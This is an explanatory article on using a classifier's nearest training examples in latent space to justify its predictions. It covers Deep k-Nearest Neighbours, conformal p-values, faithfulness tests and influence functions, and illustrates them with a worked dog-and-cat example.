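# Nearest-neighbour support in latent space as a justification for classifier predictions, and its limits

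## What does it mean to justify a prediction by its nearest training examples?

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into a fixed set of classes. When it classifies a new photograph as "dog", it gives no reason. One way to supply a reason is to show the photograph beside the few training photographs that the classifier encodes most similarly. These examples seem to support the prediction if people labelled all of them "dog".

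*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) contains a well-known display of this kind, from a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of five test photographs, it shows the six training photographs whose representations inside the network were closest. The retrieved dogs and elephants appear in a variety of poses, and the retrieved photographs are generally not close to the test photograph when compared pixel by pixel. The display was meant to probe what the network had learned, and using the same six photographs to justify a single prediction is a more demanding use of them.

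### Codes and distances

To a computer a photograph is a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. A network transforms this list in layers. The first layer typically takes weighted sums of the numbers and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, the next layer does the same to the result, and so on. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, where they go on to look for neighbours at every layer, write the whole computation as nested functions:

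f(x) = fₗ₋₁( … f₁( f₀(x) ) )

Here x is the input and l is the number of layers. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many passes through the labelled examples to reduce the error in the output.

The **latent code** of an input is the list of numbers, or activations, that the network computes for it at a chosen layer, by default the last one before the output. In the ImageNet network the code has 4,096 numbers. Such a list fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the **latent space**, and every training photograph has its own point there. After the code only one step remains. The final layer, or **linear head**, computes a score for each class c,

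score of c = w_c · h + b_c

where h is the latent code, w_c a list of weights for that class and b_c a constant. The dot tells us to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

To speak of the nearest codes one needs a **distance**, a rule that says how far apart two codes are. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points a and b:

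d(a, b) = √( (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)² )

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the codes, seen from the origin of the space:

d_cos(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. If one code is exactly twice another, their cosine distance is zero, however long the line between them.

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for networks that read text. After training, one runs every training example through the network again and stores its code. When a new input arrives, one computes its code, measures the distance from it to each stored code, and keeps the k training examples with the smallest distances, called the input's **k nearest neighbours**. These neighbours then vote with their labels, and the most frequent label wins. This vote is calculated separately from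 the network's own prediction, which still comes from the linear head.

### Why codes and not pixels

Searching for neighbours among the raw pictures, without the network, works less well because pixel distance compares two pictures position by position. A dog that moves a little to the left becomes a distant picture, while a cat on the same lawn may stay close. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) measured how often the single nearest training example belongs to the class the model predicted. The average was 62% under Euclidean distance and 67% under cosine with raw inputs, compared with 88% and 89% with codes from the last hidden layer.

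The improvement is gradual from layer to layer. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared the label of the nearest training example with the network's own prediction for 1,000 test images at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the two matched for 33% of images when the neighbours came from the first layer and 88% when they came from the last. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they matched for 96% at the first layer and 99.8% at the last. The later layers add less on MNIST because images of the same digit vary much less than photographs of the same kind of animal.

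Pixel neighbours also contain no information about the network, and this would be true even if they matched the predictions perfectly. A good classifier, a bad one and an untrained one would all get the same "explanation". Hanawa and colleagues checked for this problem by ranking the training examples twice, once with a trained network and once with a randomly initialised one. If the ranking hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network has learned. Raw inputs necessarily failed the check, because ranking by them does not use the network, whereas last-layer codes passed it under both distances.

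There is also a mathematical reason to prefer the last layer. The linear head's only input is the code, so two pictures with the same code get the same scores. If the codes differ, the scores for class c differ by at most ‖w_c‖ times the Euclidean distance between the codes. This bound does not guarantee that pictures with nearby codes get the same label, since a small difference in scores can change the label near the boundary between two classes.

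### From voting to explaining

Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the k-nearest-neighbour rule in 1951 as a classification method in its own right. The rule predicts by a vote among the k training examples nearest to the input, so those examples fully account for the prediction. If the answer is "dog", anyone can see why by looking at the neighbours and their labels.

Rich Caruana and colleagues applied the idea to a classifier that does not predict by a vote among neighbours. In *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods* (1999), they used a neural network that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. To explain a prediction for a new patient, they computed the Euclidean distance between the network's hidden-layer activations for that patient and those for every patient in the training set, then presented the closest training patients. Keane and Kenny (2019),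 in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, note that the 1999 paper contains no detailed results on how well this worked and no user trials. They also mention a South Korean group that had a similar idea at about the same time but compared the original input features, weighted by their importance to the network, instead of hidden activations.

Researchers still build on the 1999 proposal. *NObSP* (2026), for example, describes a method that splits a network's output into contributions and retrieves the training examples whose contributions have the highest cosine similarity to the input's. But the neighbours in Caruana's proposal don't make the prediction, as they do in Fix and Hodges's method, so anyone who uses them to justify it has to explain how they relate to it.

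### Three claims

Hanawa and colleagues give the usual form of such an explanation, in which the model classifies an image as a cat "because similar images I saw in the past were also cat". This explanation combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

The most modest claim is a **description**: the network encodes these training examples much as it encodes this input. To test it, one states the layer and the distance rule, computes the distances, and checks, as Hanawa and colleagues did, that the result depends on the trained network. This description is easy to get right, but it may not tell a person much, because the distance does not show whether the pictures are alike in the animal, the pose or the lawn. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, praise past cases as real evidence whose truth is seldom in question, but warn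 that novices may miss the relevance of a case if they lack the knowledge built into the similarity measure. Eyke Hüllermeier likewise argues in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) that a user who cannot see why two cases count as similar will hardly accept one as an explanation of the other.

The word "because" adds the claim that these examples caused the network's prediction. An ordinary network does not use its training pictures when it classifies a new one. They can affect the prediction only through the weights, which thousands or millions of other pictures also shaped. The natural test is to remove the neighbours from the training set, train again and see whether the prediction changes. Yadav and Chaudhuri did this for 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing between 1 and 20 neighbours. The predicted label changed for at most 1% of the MNIST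 images. On CIFAR-10 it changed for 19% to 23%, but removing 20 neighbours changed no more labels than removing one. Even the CIFAR-10 figure is weak evidence of causation, because two networks trained from scratch on the same data can disagree on some images, and the experiment had no comparison run in which the neighbours stayed in. The network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, also went down after the removal for roughly 70% of the CIFAR-10 images. We would expect the opposite if the neighbours had supported the predictions.

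Some designers avoid the difficulty by changing the network. *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) trains a model to link each prediction to supporting training examples as part of its normal operation, rather like a learned nearest-neighbour classifier. An ordinary classifier has no such link, so the claim that its nearest training examples caused a prediction must be tested by experiment.

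Most people shown six training pictures of dogs probably care less about the network's history than about the photograph being classified. They take the pictures as evidence that the prediction is right. Testing this requires many inputs with known true labels, to see whether predictions with well-matched neighbours are correct more often than the rest. Having neighbours is not evidence by itself, because every input has some. The ImageNet network's first choice was wrong for 37.5% of its test photographs, and each of those photographs also had six closest training pictures.

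In a case from Keane and Kenny's survey, a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The image's nearest training examples were labelled 0, matching the prediction, but they looked like sixes. The justification therefore described the examples' labels accurately even though the prediction was wrong. Someone shown only the labels would have been reassured, but seeing the images would have made them suspect the training data. The labels and images do not establish whether those examples caused the mistake, but one could find out by correcting the labels and retraining the network.

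### Agreement and closeness

The **support** that neighbours give to a label has two parts. **Label agreement** is the share of the k neighbours that carry the label. **Closeness** is how near they are to the input. In a small invented example, a network gives each picture a code of two numbers, (x, y), and its training set holds three pictures of dogs and three of cats. The head outputs "dog" when the dog score minus the cat score, x − y − 0.75, is positive. A new picture has the code (3, 2).

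| Training example | Code | Euclidean distance from (3, 2) | x − y − 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3.5, 2) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| cat | (3, 3) | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| cat | (2, 3) | 1.41 | −1.75 |
| dog | (5, 2) | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| cat | (1, 3) | 2.24 | −2.75 |
| dog | (6, 3) | 3.16 | 2.25 |

The head classifies all six training examples correctly. For the new picture it computes 3 − 2 − 0.75 = 0.25 and outputs "dog". The three nearest neighbours are a dog and two cats, so the label agreement for "dog" is one third and the vote goes to "cat".

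Both calculations are correct, but the head uses only the difference between x and y, whereas Euclidean distance uses both numbers. If the new picture moves from (3, 2) to (4, 3), the difference stays at 1, so the head's result is still 0.25. But the three nearest training examples are now a cat at distance 1.00, a dog at 1.12 and a dog at 1.41, so the vote changes to "dog". We can't tell from the six codes which prediction is right for the original picture, because we haven't specified what it shows.

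Label agreement also does not show how close the neighbours are. At (3, 2), the nearest neighbour is very close and has the predicted label, yet agreement is low. If the picture were at (40, 2) instead, its three nearest neighbours would all be dogs, the head would also output "dog", and agreement would be perfect. But the nearest dog would be 34 units away, in a training set where no two codes are more than 5 units apart. Reporting only that all three neighbours agree would leave this out, and the omission matters most for inputs unlike the training data. Reporting the distance as well helps only if the reader has something to compare it with. Agreement always lies between 0 and 1, but a distance of 34 is large here only because the training codes are so close together. In a network with a different scale of activations, 34 could be the ordinary distance between two photographs of the same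 dog.

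## How is the support for a prediction calculated?

The simplest figure for support is label agreement, which counts every neighbour the same, whether it lies almost on top of the input or at the edge of the group. A distance-weighted share counts near neighbours for more:

weighted agreement(y) = (sum of wᵢ over neighbours with yᵢ = y) / (sum of wᵢ over all k neighbours)

Here yᵢ is the label of neighbour i, and its weight wᵢ shrinks as its distance dᵢ from the input grows. Common choices are wᵢ = 1/dᵢ and wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/L), where the constant L sets how fast the weight falls.

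The choice of weights can change which class wins the vote. The three nearest neighbours of the picture at (3, 2) were a dog at distance 0.50 and cats at 1.00 and 1.41, which gave "dog" a plain agreement of one third. With the weights 1/dᵢ, the share for "dog" becomes 2 / (2 + 1 + 0.71) = 0.54, and "dog" wins, in line with the linear head. With exponential weights and L = 1, its share is 0.498, and "cat" wins narrowly. The network and the picture are the same in all three calculations, so a weighted share means little unless one also states the weights.

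Weighted agreement still does not show how close the neighbours are to the input, because dividing by the total weight cancels any remoteness they have in common. The picture at (40, 2) gets a weighted agreement of 1 even though its three nearest neighbours, all dogs, are more than 30 units away. Judging either kind of share also requires knowing how much agreement ordinary inputs get for their true labels, since an agreement of two thirds may be poor for clean handwritten digits but quite ordinary for blurred photographs.

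### Deep k-Nearest Neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel's method makes that comparison using neighbours from every layer of the network, not just the last. It doesn't change how the network is trained. After training, it runs every training example through the network and stores each layer's output with the example's label. A separate set of labelled examples, the **calibration set**, is not used for training.

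To classify a new input x, the method proceeds as follows.

1. Run x through the network and keep its code at each of the l layers.
2. At each layer λ, find the k training examples whose stored codes have the highest cosine similarity to the code of x, which is the same as the smallest cosine distance.
3. Collect the labels of these k examples, repeats included, in a list Ω_λ.
4. For every possible label j, count the entries in all the lists that differ from j.

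The count in the last step is the **nonconformity** of x with the label j:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{ i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j }|

It is 0 if every neighbour at every layer carries the label j, and l × k if none does.

Measuring the distance to every stored code in step 2 would be slow, so Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing. Its hash functions tend to put codes with a small angle between them into the same bucket. The search then compares x only with codes in the same bucket, so it can miss a true neighbour in another bucket.

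A raw count is hard to interpret because it gives each layer the same weight. Neighbours at early layers often have the wrong label, even for easy pictures. In Yadav and Chaudhuri's test on CIFAR-10, the nearest example at the first layer matched the network's prediction only a third of the time. An ordinary photograph may therefore have dozens of neighbours with the wrong label from the early layers alone.

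The calibration set shows how many are normal. One computes the nonconformity of each calibration example with its own true label and gathers the results in a list A. The **p-value** of label j for the new input is then

p_j(x) = |{ α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j) }| / |A|

The p-value for label j is the share of calibration examples that fit their true labels no better than x fits j. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's **credibility**, and 1 minus the second-largest p-value is its **confidence**. A prediction can easily have high credibility and low confidence, or the reverse, because credibility depends on how well the predicted label fits and confidence depends on how poorly the second-best label fits.

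Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, apply the method to text but skip the calibration. They report "conformity", the percentage of neighbours across all layers that belong to the predicted class. Conformity is easier to explain than a p-value but, like plain agreement, it comes with no standard for judging whether a value is high. They also describe labelling each stored code with the network's own prediction for that training example, whereas Papernot and McDaniel use the label in the data set. If someone mislabelled a training image of a 6 as a 0, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber's version could count it as a vote for 6, while Papernot and McDaniel's would count it as a vote for 0.

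### The picture at (3, 2) again

Suppose that the small network for dogs and cats has only one layer to search, with k = 3 and Euclidean distance in place of cosine, and that ten calibration pictures have the nonconformity scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Six of them had three neighbours with the right label, and one had none. With three neighbours a label can get only four different p-values:

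| Neighbours with another label | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | p-value with the "+1" correction (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The new picture's neighbours are one dog and two cats. "Dog" therefore has nonconformity 2 and a p-value of 0.2, while "cat" has nonconformity 1 and a p-value of 0.4. The method predicts "cat" with credibility 0.4 and confidence 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The linear head outputs "dog" for the same code.

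The credibility of 0.4 here is the support for "cat", the class the nearest-neighbour method predicts. Justifying the head's prediction of "dog" requires the p-value for "dog", which is 0.2. The distinction matters only when the two classifiers disagree, as they do here, because reporting "credibility 0.4" beside the head's prediction would present the support for "cat" as support for "dog".

The two p-values add up to 0.6, so they cannot be the probabilities of the two labels. They also do not fall in equal steps as more neighbours have a different label. The first such neighbour lowers the p-value from 1.0 to 0.4, because most of the calibration pictures had none. On a harder task, where ordinary pictures have neighbours with mixed labels, the first one would lower the p-value much less.

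### What the p-values guarantee

The step from counts to p-values comes from conformal prediction, a general statistical framework. Its original form required training the classifier afresh for every new input, which the calibration set makes unnecessary. The framework rests on one assumption, exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain it informally as the idea that a sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from a single source satisfy it. If the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, then for any number e between 0 and 1

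P( p-value of the true label ≤ e ) ≤ e

Suppose we rank 99 calibration examples and one new input, each with its true label, by nonconformity. If every order is equally likely, the new input has a 5% chance of being among the five least conforming, which it must be for its p-value to be 0.05 or less. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the guarantee of at most a 5% chance still holds. Training examples can't replace the calibration set because the network has already been fitted to them, so they would look more conforming than new inputs.

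The argument counts the new input among the hundred. The usual formula accordingly adds 1 above and below the line:

p_j(x) = (1 + |{ α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j) }|) / (1 + |A|)

The 2018 formula omits this correction. Without it, an input stranger than every calibration example gets a p-value of 0, and with ten calibration examples the true label can get a p-value of 0 in up to one case in eleven. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that leaving out the 1 in related tests based on random reshuffling can badly inflate the error rate in small samples. With 750 calibration examples, the omission changes a p-value by little more than 0.001 at most, so it hardly affects Papernot and McDaniel's results.

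The guarantee does not support reading a confidence of 0.8 as an 80% chance that "cat" is right, although Papernot and McDaniel explain confidence in terms of the probability that another label is the true one. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, stress that the probability applies to the procedure before anyone has seen the data, and they show why with prediction regions. A region is the set of all labels whose p-values exceed e, and it contains the true label in at least a fraction 1 − e of cases.

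For the picture at (3, 2), the corrected p-values give a region for e = 0.1 that contains both "dog" and "cat". If the picture shows a dog or a cat, this region is certain to be right, though its nominal rate of being right is 90%. The region for e = 0.5 is empty, so it is certain to be wrong, though its nominal rate is 50%. Both rates can hold over a long run of pictures, but neither is the chance that the region for this picture is right.

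The guarantee also limits only how often credibility is low. Credibility is the largest of the p-values, so it is never below the true label's p-value, and at most 2% of exchangeable inputs have a credibility of 0.02 or less. An input with such a value is either one of these rare cases or from a different distribution, which is why credibility has attracted interest as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. High credibility does not guarantee a correct prediction, because the theory sets no upper limit on the p-values of wrong labels. For example, if all the neighbours of a photograph carry the same wrong label, that label gets a p-value of 1. Experiments are needed to establish whether predictions with high credibility are more often correct.

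Proof that the p-values are valid is also no evidence that the latent codes are good, or that the neighbours found with them are good reasons for a prediction. Shafer and Vovk point out that the guarantee holds for any nonconformity measure, so even a score drawn at random, without using the network, would satisfy it. A poor measure produces large prediction regions that exclude few labels.

The condition itself may not hold. Huang, Lala and Jha (2024) tested *CONFINE*, a later method of the same family, on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images whose test patients differ from its training patients. With codes from the layer before the output, the regions contained the true label far less often than the target rate. The shortfall disappeared when they shuffled all the images and split them again at random. The original split matches hospital use, where a classifier is applied to new patients.

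Even when the overall rate is right, the rates for individual classes can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that only four of the ten classes reached the target. All ten reached it when the p-value of label j was computed from calibration examples of class j alone. This class-wise calibration is not always enough. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, tested a very small language model on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Their method, run on the model's codes, answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false". Yet the overall rate looked acceptable, and mean credibility on the "false" questions was still 0.576, compared with 0.645 on the "true" ones. Class-wise calibration narrowed the gap in coverage but did not close it.

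### Accuracy

Deep k-Nearest Neighbours replaces the linear head's decision with its own, which could make the classifier worse. Papernot and McDaniel tested this on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). They chose k = 75 after searching over settings. For calibration, they set aside 750 test images each from MNIST and SVHN, and 850 from GTSRB because it has more classes.

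| Classifier | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.2% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbours | 99.1% | 90.9% | 93.6% |

The differences are too small to matter. Wallace and colleagues found the same for text, also with k = 75. In ten comparisons, covering two kinds of network and five tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, the accuracies never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

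However, two methods with similar accuracy can still give different predictions for the same image. On SVHN, the network misclassifies 9.4% of images and the neighbour method 9.1%, so they would disagree on 18.5% of images if they never erred on the same one. The actual rate of disagreement is probably much lower, but it cannot be calculated from accuracy alone. This rate matters to anyone who wants to use the neighbours to justify the network's predictions.

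The networks in the 2018 tests were also tiny, with three layers of image filters and one or two layers on top. Huang and colleagues tried the method on six data sets, some with larger networks. It ran out of memory on five. On the sixth, which involved diagnosing Covid-19 from wearable sensors, it scored 96.41%, compared with 98.07% for the plain network.

### Storage and search

The memory problem comes mostly from the early layers. In the MNIST network that Papernot and McDaniel describe, the first layer turns each image into 12,544 numbers and the third into 128. At four bytes per number, the codes of the 60,000 training images take up about 3 gigabytes for the first layer and 31 megabytes for the third. Larger networks need more memory because they have more and larger layers, and the method stores codes for every layer.

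Restricting the search to the last layer before the output removes most of this burden, but that layer alone still needs about 20 gigabytes for the 1.2 million training photographs of the ImageNet network. Both the storage and the time for an exact search grow in proportion to the number of stored examples times the length of the code. The linear head, by contrast, needs only one list of weights per class, however many training examples there were.

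Hashing shortens the search at the risk of missing neighbours. A few misses hardly affect a vote among 75 neighbours at each of several layers, but they may matter a good deal when a justification displays only the three nearest examples, since the best one could be absent. Wallace and colleagues wanted accurate explanations, so they replaced hashing with a k-d tree, which divides the space into nested boxes and lets the search skip any box too far away to contain a nearer point. This finds the exact neighbours but takes longer.

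### Scores that use distances

Calibration cannot restore the closeness that a count of labels leaves out. The method of Huang and colleagues keeps the p-values but searches one layer only and replaces the count with a ratio:

α(x, j) = (mean distance to the k nearest examples with label j) / (mean distance to the k nearest examples with other labels)

They use cosine distance, but the small example here uses Euclidean distance with k = 3. The picture at (3, 2) has a ratio of 1.22 for "dog" and 0.82 for "cat", so "cat" still fits better. The ratio improves on the count at (40, 2), where the count gave "dog" perfect support. The ratio for "dog" there is 0.93, close to 1, the value at which neither label is nearer. A picture at (5.5, 2.5), among the dogs, would get 0.33. If calibration pictures of dogs typically have ratios near 0.33, the remote picture will get a low p-value.

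Huang and colleagues give two examples from tissue images. In the first, the method correctly predicted fatty tissue with a credibility of 0.773. The nearest examples of that class were at distances of about 0.03, and those of other classes were beyond 0.2. In the second, the method misclassified tissue around a tumour with a credibility of 0.045, and both groups were at distances between 0.12 and 0.17. Huang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the two cases can't be used to estimate how often low credibility identifies an error.

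On PathMNIST the ratio also raised accuracy from 90.65% to 94.22%. These figures probably overstate the gain, because Huang and colleagues picked the layer and the number of neighbours that gave the highest test accuracy. They also removed every training example that the network misclassifies from the pool of possible neighbours. This makes the vote less noisy, but the neighbours shown to users become weaker evidence, because they never include similar training images that the network got wrong, which are perhaps the most useful ones to see.

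Vellore and Jha apply the same ratio and filter to language models. For one yes-or-no question, the distances to both classes were between 0.16 and 0.17, the credibility was 0.379, and the region contained both answers. Vellore and Jha call the neighbours a check on plausibility and consistency, "not a causal explanation".

Distance can also be used only to rank the neighbours. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) defines the nonconformity of a label as the rank of the nearest neighbour that carries it. For the picture at (3, 2) this is 1 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", so the head's label fits better by this score. The paper compares the score with a one-layer version of Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, which counts labels among 75 neighbours. The comparison covered eleven image data sets and used codes from CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and captions, with a distance fitted to each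 task. At a permitted error rate of 10%, the prediction regions contained 4.26 labels on average when based on counts and 2.33 when based on ranks. Both kinds of region contained the true label in more than 90% of cases, so the counts were valid but gave larger regions than necessary.

To save data, Feng and colleagues drew the neighbours from the calibration set. This loses the strict guarantee, but a run with separate sets gave closely matching results. At the 10% error rate, a method that used a fitted classifier's class scores and no neighbours did better than the neighbour-based methods, needing 2.21 labels. At 5%, the ranks did better, needing 4.77 labels compared with 5.28 for the best method based on class scores alone.

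## Do the neighbours show how the classifier reached its prediction?

An explanation is **faithful** if it reflects how the model reached its output. Whether neighbours can provide a faithful explanation depends on their role in the calculation. An ordinary network's linear head computes the prediction without them, whereas a classifier such as Deep k-Nearest Neighbours computes it from the neighbours' votes.

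### Letting the neighbours decide

A neighbour vote can replace the linear head of an ordinary network after the network has been trained as usual. Lee, Clarke and colleagues did this in *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, as part of a NASA project on drones that follow forest trails. Their network classifies a camera image by whether the drone is heading left of the trail, along it or right of it. The three training images closest to the camera image by cosine distance vote on the heading.

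Su, Li and Lease (2023) did the same with three language models in *Wrapper Boxes*. They used ToxiGen, a set of harmful and benign statements, and e-SNLI, a set of 569,033 sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Data | Network | Accuracy with its own output layer | Accuracy with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest trails | small image network | 89.1% | 89.8% |
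| ToxiGen | BART-large | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| ToxiGen | DeBERTa-large | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| ToxiGen | Flan-T5-large | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| e-SNLI | BART-large | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| e-SNLI | DeBERTa-large | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| e-SNLI | Flan-T5-large | 90.9% | 90.2% |

The vote never lowers accuracy by more than 0.8 percentage points here, and it sometimes raises it by as much. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether the kinds of mistakes have changed. With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, accuracy rose, but the share of toxic statements that the classifier caught fell from 73.9% to 68.3%.

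A poor choice of layer can reduce accuracy far more. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, let neighbours vote at each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a standard image network. On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the network itself at layers 16 and 19. At layer 15 it was much less accurate, and the neighbours of a test photograph of a car included images from several other classes. On MNIST and a set of clothing pictures, the middle layers gave the best results. Users therefore have to find a good layer by trial, and a vote at a middle layer ignores everything the network computes after that layer.

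Su and colleagues state that their neighbours explain the vote, not the original network. The gain in faithfulness comes from replacing the classifier, so it is lost if the linear head is kept. Even for the vote, the neighbours explain only the step from the code to the label. The layers that compute the code are as opaque as before, although Lee and colleagues call the prediction process completely transparent to the user.

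Seeing which neighbours voted is still useful. In their first experiments, Lee and colleagues got nearly perfect accuracy, and they could see from the neighbours that this was because almost every test image had a near-identical frame from the same video in the training set. They split the video again with gaps between training and test frames, and the figures in the table come from that split. Looking up the neighbours in a network with a linear head would also have exposed the problem. Neighbours can accurately show how the classifier reached a prediction even when the prediction is wrong. All three neighbours agreed in 261 of the 531 cases that the voting classifier got wrong. In some of the odd cases that Lee and colleagues picked out, the classifier matched a path to rock walls of similar colour and texture, though a drone should fly along a path and turn away from a wall.

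The display may also show only some of the neighbours that vote. If 75 vote and the user sees three, those three may favour a different label from the one predicted. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest examples whose majority matches the prediction. This makes the display consistent with the prediction, but it hides disagreement that the user might want to know about. Using a small k lets the display show every neighbour, but may reduce accuracy.

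### When closeness fixes the output

With a linear head, one can still ask how close a neighbour must be for the head to give it the same label. Let a be the predicted class for the code h. Its lead over another class c is the difference between their scores:

g_c(h) = (w_a − w_c) · h + b_a − b_c

Moving from h to a neighbour's code h′ changes this lead by (w_a − w_c) · (h′ − h). The change is greatest when the move runs parallel to w_a − w_c, so it can never exceed ‖w_a − w_c‖ times the Euclidean distance between the codes. If that product is smaller than the lead, class a stays ahead of c. It stays ahead of every other class if the distance is below

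r = the smallest value of g_c(h) / ‖w_a − w_c‖ over all classes c other than a

This **same-prediction radius** is the distance from the code to the nearest point where the head's output changes. For the picture at (3, 2), "dog" leads "cat" by 0.25. The weight difference (1, −1) has length 1.41, so the radius is 0.25/1.41 = 0.18. The nearest neighbour is 0.50 away, so the radius doesn't guarantee that any neighbour gets the same output. The head does output "dog" for the nearest neighbour, but only because of the direction in which it lies. For a training example equally far away on the other side, at (2.5, 2), the lead of "dog" over "cat" would be 2.5 − 2 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the head would output "cat".

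The radius guarantees the neighbour's predicted label, not its true label. The head would certainly output "dog" for a neighbour at distance 0.10, even if that neighbour showed a cat. Running the head on the neighbour's code would also give its prediction, but the radius guarantees that every code between the two gets the same label, so none of the small differences between them can change the class. This guarantee applies only to Euclidean distance. For example, the code (1.5, 1) is at cosine distance zero from (3, 2), yet the head outputs "cat" for it.

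Inside the radius, the same weights produce both outputs, so neither output explains the other.

### Would the prediction change without these examples?

For the linear head, a formula shows how training examples affect the prediction through the weights. Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, give a version of a known result that writes the score of a class as a sum over all n training examples:

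score of c = 1/(2λn) × Σᵢ (y_ic − p_ic)(hᵢ · h)

Here y_ic is 1 if example i has label c and 0 otherwise, p_ic is the network's predicted probability of c for that example, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The formula leaves out the constant b_c. It is exact only if training used the penalty and stopped where the gradient of the total loss with respect to the weights was zero.

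Each term multiplies the similarity of two codes, hᵢ · h, by the error the network still makes on example i. Suppose the network gives a close neighbour a probability of 0.999 for its own label, but gives another training example with the same value of hᵢ · h only 0.6. The errors are 0.001 and 0.4, so the second example contributes 400 times as much to the score of that label. If a network has learned its easy examples well, its current score may come mostly from harder ones, but a display of nearest neighbours ignores the error. This argument assumes an idealised network, and Crabbé and colleagues note that deep networks rarely satisfy the second condition. When they used the formula with only a sample of the training examples, the results were very poor, though leaving out most of the sum also breaks the formula's assumptions.

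Removing each training example in turn and retraining would measure its effect directly, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as typically infeasible. **Influence functions** estimate the effect from a single trained network:

influence of z on x = −∇L(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on the training example z would change with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the trained weights would move if z counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇L(x) turns this movement into a change in the loss on the new input x. A negative result means that z helps reduce the loss on x. Multiplying the result by −1/n estimates the effect of removing z altogether.

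Koh and Liang checked these estimates in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, the estimates closely matched actual retraining on MNIST. In deep networks they often don't, and Bae and colleagues investigate why in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They find that influence functions come closer to estimating the effect of removing the example while keeping the predictions close to those of the already trained network. For large language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

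Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because training involves randomness. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns of this problem, which also weakened Yadav and Chaudhuri's evidence on CIFAR-10. A convincing test therefore needs several networks trained with the examples and several trained without them.

Similarity and influence can rank training examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training documents, using seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, as influence functions do, and others used the model's internal codes, external measures of similarity or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately, but agreement between types was low and depended on the task. The paper also cites a 2021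 comparison by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, which found only modest correlation between similarity and gradient methods. Because gradient methods give uncertain estimates of influence, low agreement does not prove that the neighbours are the wrong examples.

Retraining experiments give stronger evidence. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, changed a few training labels, retrained the network and checked whether its prediction for a given person changed. On three small data sets, where they could try every eligible label, changing a single label changed the prediction for 65 of 313 test cases. Within a limited number of attempts, ranking by Euclidean distance in the embedding space found such a label for 28 cases, and random choice found one for 31. On four larger data sets, with 800 test cases, the two methods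 succeeded 39 times each.

Kim and colleagues' own ranking succeeded in 61 of the 65 cases, and in 113 cases on the larger sets. It combines a linear model of the training process with a count of the hidden neurons that are either on for both inputs or off for both. Similarity inside the network can therefore be part of a good search for influential examples, even where Euclidean distance does not help. However, the data were tables about people, such as credit records, and changing a label is different from removing an example. Kim and colleagues also tried influence functions, but these took from about one hour to 70 hours per test case on a small data set.

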